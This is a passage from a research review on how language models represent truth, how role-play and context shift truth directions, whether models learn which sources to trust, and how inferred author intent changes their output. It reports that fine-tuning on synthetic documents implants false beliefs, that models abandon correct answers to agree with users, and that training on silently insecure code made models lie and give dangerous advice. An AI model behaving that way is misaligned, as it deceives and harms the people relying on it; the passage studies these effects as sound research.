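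A network can therefore represent both the correct answer and someone else's answer, as Joshi and colleagues' small arithmetic network also seemed to. If everyone in the texts used to train a probe is correct, the labels for "true" and "what this person believes" are identical, and the probe could learn either.

### What the preceding text supports

Schouten and colleagues tested for an effect of context without mentioning anyone's beliefs. Each of their tests has a premise and a hypothesis. In one, the premise describes a picture of four children playing in water, and the hypothesis says that the children are wet. The model doesn't get the picture, so it can judge the hypothesis only from the premise. Other tests use school science, such as the premise that New York lies in the northern hemisphere and the hypothesis that its shortest days come in December. The prompts label each premise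 correct or incorrect.

On the science questions, Schouten and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 2 7B using hypotheses without premises, then added the premises. With the premises described as correct in the prompt, the probe's average probability rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for supported hypotheses and fell from 0.50 to 0.24 for contradicted ones. With the same premises described as incorrect, the averages were 0.59 for supported hypotheses and 0.41 for contradicted ones.

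The label "incorrect" would have made no difference if the model had relied on its own knowledge of where New York is. If it had fully accepted the label, the premise should not have made a supported hypothesis any more probable. The result was between these two predictions, but closer to the second. In the later layers of another model, OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive to the labels than the pretrained version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

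Some of the sensitivity to context is unrelated to evidence. On average, unrelated premises shifted the same probe's output 0.90 times as much as relevant ones, and premises made of random characters shifted it 1.04 times as much. For the best probe trained with premises present, these figures fell to 0.58 and 0.52. A shift along a truth direction after a change of context is therefore weak evidence of inference, unless an irrelevant change of the same length produces a smaller shift.

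Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the premises in Llama 2 13B, shifting the activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false". Supported hypotheses then became less probable, by at most about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones became more probable. This suggests that the network uses the direction to draw conclusions from the text. But they measured the effect with the same direction, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model's answers would change.

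*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" describes no real event, but the probes put it on the same side as a true statement about the boiling point of water. The common feature may be that a well-informed author would assert both, since most people who write about Frodo are describing the novel accurately.

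Ying and colleagues then separated truth from what the user expects. In this dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user has asked for false statements, they count the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked objective truth would have an AUROC close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC close to 1. Probes trained on the ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

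A single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction alongside narrower ones. But such a probe has to classify false statements as honest when the prompt asks for dishonesty, so it can't be tracking objective truth alone. It may be closer to tracking whether a statement is what the situation calls for. Steering along the general directions slightly reduced the model's performance, while steering along the narrower ones made the model more confident in correct answers.

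Users can also hold false beliefs, and assistants sometimes adopt them. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which a model first answered a science question one way, then switched when a user who claimed to have a PhD preferred a different answer. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected these switches only moderately well in the pretrained Llama 70B, with an AUROC of 0.74, and less well in the chat version, at 0.62. Post-training therefore seems to make the network represent agreement with a mistaken user less like an ordinary falsehood.

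Their analysis also affects how one should compare truth directions. The usual cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, but the activations for these statements vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still give the same classifications. Ying and colleagues instead weighted the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

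$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine between two truth directions is therefore not enough to show that a model has two notions of truth.

### Honest and dishonest characters

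Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, prompted Llama 3.2 3B to answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged each character's activations at layer 14, then found the directions along which the averages varied most. The main direction separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the default assistant lay close to the honest group.

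They repeated this with characters who flatter the user and characters who criticise. For both behaviours, they reduced the activations to three numbers, one for each of the leading directions, and trained probes on those. These probes usually did better than probes that used all the activations when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Some did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset. The general pattern held in Llama 3 8B.

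Mahadik and Skapars take this as support for the view that models infer a persona and behave accordingly. But a probe with three inputs is also far less prone to overfitting than one with thousands, so compression alone could improve transfer. They compare their method with random directions and with the datasets' own leading directions, but they present the results as charts and give no average scores in the text.

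Their deception direction also differs from a truth direction. The ten questions are about what to leave out of a report or a handover, and several of the deceptive characters mislead by omission, such as a spin doctor who mentions only the good news and may say nothing false. The result suggests that models represent dishonest ways of speaking, but it doesn't show whether the spin doctor's sentences would shift a model's activations along a direction fitted to facts about capitals and chemistry.

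### When the model plays a role

The most direct tests have the model play a character who expresses false beliefs. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions to find a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B. For their first test, they told the model that it was opposite day, as in the children's game, and gave it two examples. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, and false answers now scored as more factual than true ones along that direction.

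That direction may have represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction to questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by objective truth in both cases, and found one that tracked objective truth in both. Ying and colleagues' general probe had also succeeded, although its labels under the dishonesty prompt followed the user's expectations rather than objective truth. The activations therefore contain enough information for either kind of probe, and the choice of labels determines which one researchers find.

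Even the more robust direction reversed during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a conversation in which the assistant comes to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. They measured how much higher each true answer scored than the corresponding false one. This margin went from positive to negative for questions about the subject of the conversation, but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, but it still got 95% of the general questions right.

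The same thing happened in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, although the labels there are more debatable. The effect was much the same whether Gemma or another model wrote the conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories, including one about a civilisation inside the sun, had a much weaker effect. The changes were smaller in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version changed little.

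The argument between the two copies is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that whatever fits the text counts as true, because after a few turns the text contains both positions, yet the direction follows whoever is speaking. The stories suggest that the direction also depends on whether the speaker asserts the claim in earnest. In these experiments, the direction behaves as if it tracked the current speaker's position on the subject being discussed. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe this as role-play, not as a change in what the model believes.

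In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found nearly the opposite. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they collected 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed (for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light) and 120 false statements that the person would have rejected, on matching topics. If a truth probe tracks the character's beliefs, it should separate the two sets.

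Sturgeon and colleagues induced the characters with a detailed prompt, with up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or by fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. The model adopted the identity every time with the detailed prompt and 98% of the time with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the truth probe's score for the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They conclude that this kind of role-play changes a model's output with little effect on what it represents as true.

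The fine-tuned model's behaviour under questioning supports them. The researchers had it state one of the character's false beliefs, then challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed. It defended 14% of these false claims and 65% of the true claims that the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character. For example, it could give up the aether and still speak as Darwin.

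The character did leave some trace on another measure. Under every method, scores fell less for falsehoods the person would have believed than for those he would have rejected. This held for all 15 characters under both the detailed prompt and fine-tuning. However, a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model did not show this difference, so the trace found after fine-tuning may depend on reading the changed network with a probe trained before the change.

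Another complication with the scale is that the characters' false beliefs, such as the existence of the aether, scored much higher than ordinary falsehoods even before any role-play. They scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, a rise of only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. Respectable authors once made these claims in serious prose, so the probe may be responding partly to plausibility or to how often people have written something similar. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

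### Why the role-play results disagree

The two experiments read the activations at different places. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the "yes" or "no" with which the model answers a question. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn and read them at its last token, but they report that their results hardly changed when they put the statements in the assistant's turn. This is evidence against the explanation that the network tracks the speaker's beliefs and so doesn't represent a statement as true or false by Darwin's standards when the speaker is the user.

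The content of the context is a better candidate. In the chakras conversation, the assistant makes claims about the subject of the later questions over several turns. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts describe who Darwin was and how he wrote, and the biographical examples contain facts about his life, but neither needs to mention the aether, so their model would have to infer his belief in it from his identity. Perhaps a truth direction changes readily when a speaker has asserted something but barely changes when the model has to infer what the speaker would believe. This would fit Schouten and colleagues' finding that a model largely accepts what is labelled correct in the text, as well as the unchanged results for general questions in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment.

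If so, the direction tracks an author's stated positions much more than the author's wider outlook. That is not enough to support the persona hypothesis, under which a persona's reliability should extend to subjects the author hasn't mentioned.

But the probes may also be measuring different things. After the chakras conversation, the model is likely to answer with a false "yes", and its activations may reflect how expected that answer is. Lampinen and colleagues trained their direction to ignore expected falsehoods caused by the opposite-day prompt, but it may not ignore those with other causes. They also say they can't easily verify the causal role of the activations they read, because those come after the answer. To choose between these explanations, one could have Darwin defend the aether for several turns and then apply both probes to the same claim. If only the yes-or-no probe reversed,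 the disagreement would come from the probes measuring different things.

### Training that goes deeper than a role

Sturgeon and colleagues did find training methods with larger effects. One was Open Character Training, which trains a model to prefer the character's answers to its own usual ones, then fine-tunes it on the character's descriptions of itself. After this training, Llama defended 62% of the character's false beliefs when challenged, but only 13.5% of the matching falsehoods that the character would have rejected. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

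The truth probe's scores moved in the same direction. At layer 56, the character's false beliefs gained 0.20 relative to the matching falsehoods, and the gain was positive for all 15 characters. Their absolute rise is less clear. Sturgeon and colleagues report 0.124, but describe it in one place as the absolute rise and in another as the relative gain at layer 30, so it may not be comparable with the 0.05 for ordinary fine-tuning.

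The largest change came from a model that had no historical character to play. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice, narrow training that can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible for them rose by 0.28 on the truth scale, while neutral falsehoods changed little. The model defended 56% of the false claims in the test and used 82% of them when reasoning about later questions. A character-trained model given the same amount of training showed smaller effects on all these measures.

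The fine-tuned model's truth direction had an ordinary cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original one. Ying and colleagues' comparison shows that this figure could exaggerate the difference. The original probe also gave rises at least as large as the retrained one. A bigger problem is that the atrocity statements and the historical beliefs are different sentences. Few respectable authors have denied a well-documented massacre, whereas many once wrote about the aether, so the two sets probably started at different points on the scale, with different amounts of room to move.

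## Experiments on whether models learn which sources to trust

In the experiments that changed Llama's representations most, all the training texts for a given model pushed it in the same direction. A mixed-author corpus contains both false claims and texts that contradict them, and it often names a claim's source, such as a newspaper, website or agency. If one website's claims usually match the rest of the corpus and another's usually don't, a model could learn to give more weight to new claims from the first. "Trust" here means only that a source's label affects how much its claims change the model's answers.

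### Two tags with different track records

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model learns which sources to trust when none has a prior reputation. The researchers gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string as an alias, then fine-tuned Pythia, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of short document. One kind asks and answers a question about a person under the alias, such as what they did or where they lived. The other kind, called a definition, says who the alias refers to. Each definition begins with a random six-character tag that serves as its source. Definitions with one tag are always correct, and those with another are always wrong.

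Suppose Cleopatra's alias is "xyz". In the first stage of training, one document consists of the reliable tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra". Other documents ask what xyz did and answer that xyz was a queen. A model that has learned this definition can predict these answers from what it had already learned about Cleopatra. Another document consists of the unreliable tag followed by "abc Socrates", but the answers about abc don't fit Socrates. For example, they place abc in the UK. Each tag covers 1,000 people. No document describes either tag as reliable or unreliable, so the model can learn which is which only by comparing definitions with answers in other documents.

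The second stage uses new people and aliases, with definitions but no questions. A document might be a tag followed by "qwe Curie". After training, the researchers ask what qwe did. If the model answers "scientist", it has internalised the definition, meaning it treats the definition as true when answering related questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues score all the second-stage definitions as correct, so the two groups of 320 people differ only in their tags.

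The model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training in the first stage changed how the model learned in the second. They averaged their results over 20 runs, each with new aliases, tags and groupings of the people, and describe the differences as small but significant.

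The model's training loss was almost the same for definitions with the reliable tag and those with the unreliable tag, so it had learned to reproduce "qwe Curie" equally well after either. The tag affected only whether the model used the definition to answer questions. But in the first stage, wrong definitions made the model's answers slightly worse than having no definition at all, so it had absorbed some of their content despite the contrary evidence.

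Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked the model directly for the name behind each alias. Accuracy was lower on this test, but the gap between the tags was larger. Unexpectedly, the model named people whose definitions had a tag it had never seen before more accurately than those with the reliable tag. If the first stage had taught the model to trust the reliable tag, an unknown tag should have done no better. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag, though that wouldn't explain why the unknown tag did better than the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation either. When they trained on the documents from both stages together, the reliable tag's definitions had the larger effect.

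### When the tag outweighs the evidence

Real newspapers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the share of correct definitions under the reliable tag and made the same share wrong under the unreliable tag. At 50%, the tags carried no information, and the model relied more on definitions that better matched the answers in other documents. The tags mattered more as the share increased.

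At 95%, the tag outweighed the other evidence. The model internalised the reliable tag's few wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's few correct ones, even though its training data included five answered questions about each of these people. A newspaper with an excellent record could therefore mislead such a model about a person even if other training documents contradicted the newspaper.

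The effect of the tags first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. A model can notice that a definition is wrong only if it knows, for example, that Socrates didn't live in the UK, and small models may not know enough about the people in the test. The trend therefore doesn't show that larger models are better judges of sources. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and in the larger GPT-Neo models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as another replication, but they report in an appendix that the effect seemed absent when this model was trained in two stages on questions about books, films and other creative works.

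Two further experiments show that the effect doesn't depend on language, knowledge from pretraining, or having anything like an author to model. In one, a small transformer trained from scratch learned aliases for the numbers from 0 to 99. The effect was weak but statistically clear over 50 runs. When the researchers gave this network more questions about each alias, its accuracy rose to about 99% and the definitions stopped making a difference, presumably because it could work out each number from the questions alone. In the other, an image network learned labels for grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern of pixels as the tag. It too learned more from new examples with the reliable tag.

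Word order also mattered. In the main experiment, the person's name came after the alias. When the order was reversed, as in "Cleopatra is xyz", the model did very poorly on the naming test and the tags had no effect on its performance. This fits a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A person who trusted a source would be unlikely to stop trusting it because of a change in word order.

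### How earlier training changes later learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be right. One concerns gradients. The gradient of the loss on a document points in the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let $L_D$ be the loss on a definition and $L_Q$ the loss on an answered question about the same alias. A small step of size $\eta$ that reduces $L_D$ changes the other loss by about

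$$\Delta L_Q \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_D \cdot \nabla L_Q.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning that qwe is Curie also makes "scientist" a more probable answer about qwe. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without changing its answers. The first stage could have left the model with parameters at which the gradients point in more similar directions for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one.

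To check this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the gradients for second-stage definitions before the model had trained on any of them. The gradients for a definition and its questions were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag, as measured by both cosine similarity and the inner product, which is the quantity in the formula. The distance between the gradients did not show this pattern, but the reliable definitions also had larger gradients, which increases the distance.

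The cause of the alignment is less clear. Earlier theoretical work suggests that training on small batches of documents favours parameters at which different batches have similar gradients. Aligning correct definitions with their questions raises the training loss less than aligning wrong ones. If this is the cause, larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and the effect almost disappeared when each batch contained nearly all the data. However, the model's accuracy also fell on every group of questions, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't regard the result as conclusive.

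The other explanation is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on which of the two tags they have, and learn to retrieve only those with the reliable tag. It would then store new definitions with that tag in a form it has already learned to retrieve.

In a simple version of this, the model would recall the definition's tag when it answers a question about qwe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the tag from the model's activations on such questions. With the usual word order, the probes couldn't detect which tag the definition had, or even whether the alias had a definition. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The tags affected learning in both orders, so the model apparently doesn't need to recall the source to favour its claims. A linear probe could miss a more complicated representation, but this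 is some evidence that the source's reliability has its effect when the model learns a claim, and that the model may have no record of the source later.

### TechNews and BusinessNews

An earlier experiment gave the sources names and let a model compare their claims directly. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For example, TechNews might report that a chatbot answers in German, and BusinessNews that it gives international calling codes. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, each matching one of the two sources. They defined the reliability of TechNews as the share of these unsourced descriptions that matched it. They fine-tuned the pretrained 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on all of this data,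 then asked it to describe the other 20 chatbots.

| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Test answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the third row, which is the most informative, 92% of the model's answers matched TechNews. Reproducing the frequencies in the training data would have given about 75%, and always choosing the better source would have given 100%. But a modest preference for TechNews would be enough to produce a figure as high as 92% if the researchers recorded only the model's most probable answer each time. The 60% in the last row may be due to chance, since there were only 20 test chatbots, or GPT-3 may already have treated technology publications as more reliable about chatbots.

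In this test, Berglund and colleagues asked the model only to recall a description. In early experiments, the model had to act on the more reliable source's description, for example by answering in German, but the results were inconclusive. The work therefore doesn't show whether a more reliable source has more influence on what a model does.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both this experiment and Krasheninnikov and colleagues' as inference to an explanation. On this account, the model sees statements that agree with one source and contradict another, and infers that TechNews is reliable because that would explain them. A more modest interpretation also fits the results. The model may have learned only that an unsourced description usually has the same content as the one labelled "TechNews". One could try to distinguish the two interpretations by asking the fine-tuned model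 how accurate TechNews is, or by testing whether it also prefers TechNews on a subject that neither source had covered. The more modest interpretation doesn't predict success on either test.

### Source labels in pretraining

Both of these experiments used fine-tuning on small artificial datasets. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead trained networks from scratch on invented biographies, which gave details such as a person's birth date and employer, and measured how many bits of this information a network stored per parameter. One-eighth of the training text described a limited set of people, and each person's details appeared 100 times. The other seven-eighths was "junk" about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared more than once.

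Junk text in the training data reduced the amount the network stored about the people in the useful biographies by a factor of up to 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the junk reduced this amount only by a factor of two. With the token and 300 exposures, the network stored as much as it had with 100 exposures and no junk. They compare the token to a domain name, such as Wikipedia's, at the start of each of a website's pages. They conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and prioritise them without any label identifying them.

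In this experiment, text is "rich in knowledge" if its facts recur. The junk biographies were neither false nor contradicted by other text, but they weren't worth storing because their facts would almost never be useful to the network again. When the junk instead covered only 1,000 people and repeated their details many times, it did no harm. A conspiracy site that makes the same few claims on every page would therefore not resemble the harmful junk, and its domain name could mark it as worth learning from.

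Other researchers have put labels on real web pages. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document begins with its website's domain name for the first 90% of pretraining. The model is trained to predict the document but not the label. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, because a model trained only on labelled pages performs worse when users don't supply a label.

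Later experiments used different labels. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with each page's full web address did as well on standard tests as one trained on 100 billion tokens without the addresses. Labels for the page's topic and format, or a score for its educational quality, made no noticeable difference. The score is a more direct measure of quality than a web address, but a model may be able to estimate educational quality from the page itself, in which case the score would add little.

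*Beyond URLs* (2025) attributes the difference to how detailed the labels are. Fine-grained labels, including those for a page's subject and type, sped up training, while coarse ones did not. Some labels also helped when placed at the end of the document, where the model has to predict them from the text and so gets practice at inferring what kind of page it has read. With labels at the end, the model needed 80 billion tokens to match a baseline trained on 100 billion.

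These tests measure general performance, so they don't show whether the models learned more from accurate websites than from inaccurate ones. A web address could help simply because it reveals a page's subject, format and likely vocabulary.

Labels can even reduce a model's ability to infer the source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes experiments with artificial languages in which hidden properties determined the text. After a short prompt, models trained with labels for those properties were worse at inferring them than models trained without labels. With longer prompts, the models trained with labels inferred the properties about as well and did better on the final task. Learning to recognise a source from its first few words improves a model's predictions less when the training text usually includes the source's name.

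### Credible institutions and explicit warnings

If pretraining on the web teaches models to trust some kinds of source more than others, a false claim should have more effect when it comes from a respected institution. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Believe It or Not*. They had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model usually adopted the claim and applied it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

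Slocum and colleagues then rewrote the documents to change how credible they appeared. One version used only real, well-known people and institutions, another used fictional but believable ones, and a third had no affiliations or other marks of authority. These changes had no clear effect on how far the model adopted the false claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced the documents' effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more.

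The apparent conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues may come from a difference between the experiments. Their fine-tuning data showed how reliable each random tag was. The false documents about cakes were all consistent with each other, so any preference for one institution over another had to come from pretraining. None of the versions used a source with a bad reputation, either. A fairer test would attribute the claim to a professional baking institute in one version and to a notorious hoax site in the other.

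The number of documents may also have hidden an effect of the source. Models typically began to adopt the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and 40,000 may be enough to establish a claim whatever its source. Even with 40,000 documents, a claim's plausibility had a clear influence. For most of the measures, the probability the original model gave the false version explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the training worked.

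In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested plain negation by skipping the first stage and replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model was better at naming people after the "is" statements. But on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, it did no better after "is" than after "is not". The association between the alias and the person seems to have been enough to affect those answers, even when the statement was negated.

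Slocum and colleagues told the fine-tuned models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this reduced their agreement with the false claims only slightly. The effect of training was less robust for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) also found that false training documents could change models' factual answers without any special phrase in the prompt.

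Next-token prediction is a reason to expect a disclaimer at the top of a false document to have little effect by itself. After the words "the following article is false", the model still has to predict an article about baking cakes at 450°F, and learning the claim reduces its loss on every sentence. The disclaimer helps with prediction only if the training data also includes texts that reflect the claim's falsehood, such as an accurate recipe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' question-and-answer documents made the random tags useful for prediction in the same way.

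### Sources named in the prompt

When a deployed assistant searches the web, it receives several pages in its prompt, often with their addresses. It can compare the sources without further training, and its instructions can specify which ones to distrust.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) tests models on claims for which the retrieved pages disagree and the sources differ in credibility. The standard models did badly, which the paper attributes partly to their treating all the pages as equally valid. They did better when given information about each source's credibility. The models could therefore use a source's reputation when the prompt described it, but didn't reliably consider it otherwise.

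Models may have learned more about sources' reputations than this suggests. *The SMeL Test* (2025) describes a media literacy benchmark in which models answer questions or write short summaries from one or two sources, some of them untrustworthy. The models had difficulty disregarding the untrustworthy sources. Yet when the researchers ranked the sources by how much the models relied on them, the order closely matched the researchers' own judgements of quality. The models relied more on better sources, but not by enough to keep bad information out of their answers. Laubrock found a similar gap between a model's confidence ratings and its yes-or-no answers about authorship.

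*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) removes reputation as a factor by stating a source's accuracy as a number. A Gemma model and a Qwen model answered multiple-choice exam questions with a predictor's hint that pointed to one option. The prompt stated how often the predictor was right, and only this number changed while the hint stayed the same.

Bayes's rule gives a standard for comparison. Suppose that a question has four options and that a predictor with accuracy $q$ spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong ones. The hint should then multiply the odds of the option it names by

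$$\frac{q}{(1-q)/3} = \frac{3q}{1-q}.$$

At 25% accuracy, the hint gives no information, so the odds of the option it names should stay the same. At 5%, those odds should fall to about a sixth of their previous value, and at 1% to about a thirty-third. At 0%, the hint rules that option out.

Both models instead moved substantially towards the hinted option when the predictor's stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%. They also moved further towards it at 1% than at 5%, the opposite of what the formula requires. Mentioning an option therefore seems to make the models favour it more, regardless of how the prompt describes the source. The cause could be a general weakness in handling numbers or a tendency to repeat what the prompt contains, so these results don't show that the models judged the predictor to be reliable.

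A claim in the prompt can also influence a model's answers without lasting effect. Slocum and colleagues compared training on false documents with system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The prompted models used the false claims in related tasks, but often abandoned them when asked to reason from first principles or when another model argued against them, while the models trained on documents usually kept to the claims. Probes could also distinguish the prompted claims from ones the model had learned as true.

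Models can learn to ignore a source in the prompt if training rewards it. In one version of their experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition right before the question about the alias. After training, the model relied on new definitions with the reliable tag and ignored new ones with the unreliable tag. The architecture therefore allows models to ignore bad sources. Deployed models may have trouble doing so because ordinary training contains too few cases in which a model has to ignore a passage it has just read to predict what comes next.

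### Reliability or usefulness for prediction

Training can also make a model trust a label that marks only false claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model treat any false claim in its prompt like a fact from pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about many false claims. Each document began with its claim inside a special tag. The more claims they used for training, the more often the model accepted new ones. On some tests, it came close to models trained separately on each claim, but on others it fell short.

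The tagged claim was an excellent guide to the rest of the document, and next-token training rewards using whatever helps predict the text. A model that looked for reliability itself should instead have learned to distrust the tag, because what followed it contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining. Usefulness for prediction also explains the effect of the special token in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, which marked facts that would recur and did not indicate whether they were accurate.

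Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing reliability in the ordinary sense, because their tags indicated whether a definition agreed with independent evidence. But that evidence was other text in the corpus. If the questions about abc had consistently described Socrates as British, a definition that fitted the real Socrates would have counted as unreliable. The researchers warn that widespread support from conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis has the same weakness.

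Whether a model trusts sources for being accurate or for helping it predict other text, it will usually trust the same ones, because accurate sources tend to agree with each other and careless ones make different mistakes. To separate the two, one could train a model on a corpus in which an accurate source contradicts a popular error, then test which side it trusts on new claims. The accurate source might be able to earn trust against the majority through mathematics, since Krestnikov's models came to favour correct solutions somewhat even when solutions with random errors outnumbered them. One could give one source correct sums and another source sums with scattered errors, then test whether the model gives more weight to the first source's claims about vaccines.

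## How the inferred intent of an author changes what a model writes

A programmer whose last three functions each contain a small mistake will probably make another in the fourth. A model trained to predict code may therefore write worse code after buggy code, even when it could do better. OpenAI tested for this in 2021 with Codex, a family of language models it had fine-tuned on public Python code.

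### Bugs as evidence about the programmer

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes prompts that showed Codex three solved problems followed by a new one. Either all three solutions were correct or each had a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error, that often let the code run but give a wrong answer. Codex solved fewer of the 158 test problems after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size, up to 12 billion parameters. Telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little.

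The examples solved different problems, so Codex couldn't just copy their bugs. It may have inferred that the programmer was careless, or it may have learned only that buggy code tends to precede more buggy code, which is how *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains the result. After buggy examples, larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, but their performance dropped further from what it was after correct examples. One would expect this larger drop if larger models are better at noticing subtle bugs.

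Strange input could also have confused the models. The OpenAI researchers thought this unlikely, because the training data came from GitHub, which contains plenty of code with such bugs. A control with correct but equally unusual examples would have tested this explanation.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports a related experiment on seven newer models, including GPT-4. The models wrote buggy code about as often as correct code when completing bug-prone code. GPT-4's accuracy was 12.27% on this code and 29.85% on ordinary code. The models' bugs were identical to past bugs in the same code 44.44% of the time. The experiment doesn't replicate the Codex result because it compares different tasks, whereas the Codex experiment put good or bad code before the same task. Code that programmers often get wrong may also be harder for models, and the models may have memorized the identical bugs.

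### Insecure code with and without a reason

A programmer who leaves a security hole in someone's code without mentioning it may mean harm, though a bug usually suggests carelessness. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to leave such holes, using a dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python. The users never ask for insecure code, but every answer contains a vulnerability and no warning. After fine-tuning, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though the dataset contained no examples of this behavior. Researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves harmfully or otherwise against its developers' intentions, and they call it "emergent misalignment" when such behavior spreads beyond the narrow task the model was trained on.

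The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on 48 preregistered questions. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

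*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets from the original experiment. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure answers but has the user explicitly ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on either dataset.

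The educational dataset has the same answers as the original but did not have the same effect, so learning to write insecure code is not enough to make a model harmful. Betley and colleagues proposed that the difference comes from what the answers imply about whoever wrote them. Someone who secretly leaves a customer's website open to attack is malicious or reckless, while someone who gives a teacher a flawed example is only doing as the teacher asked.

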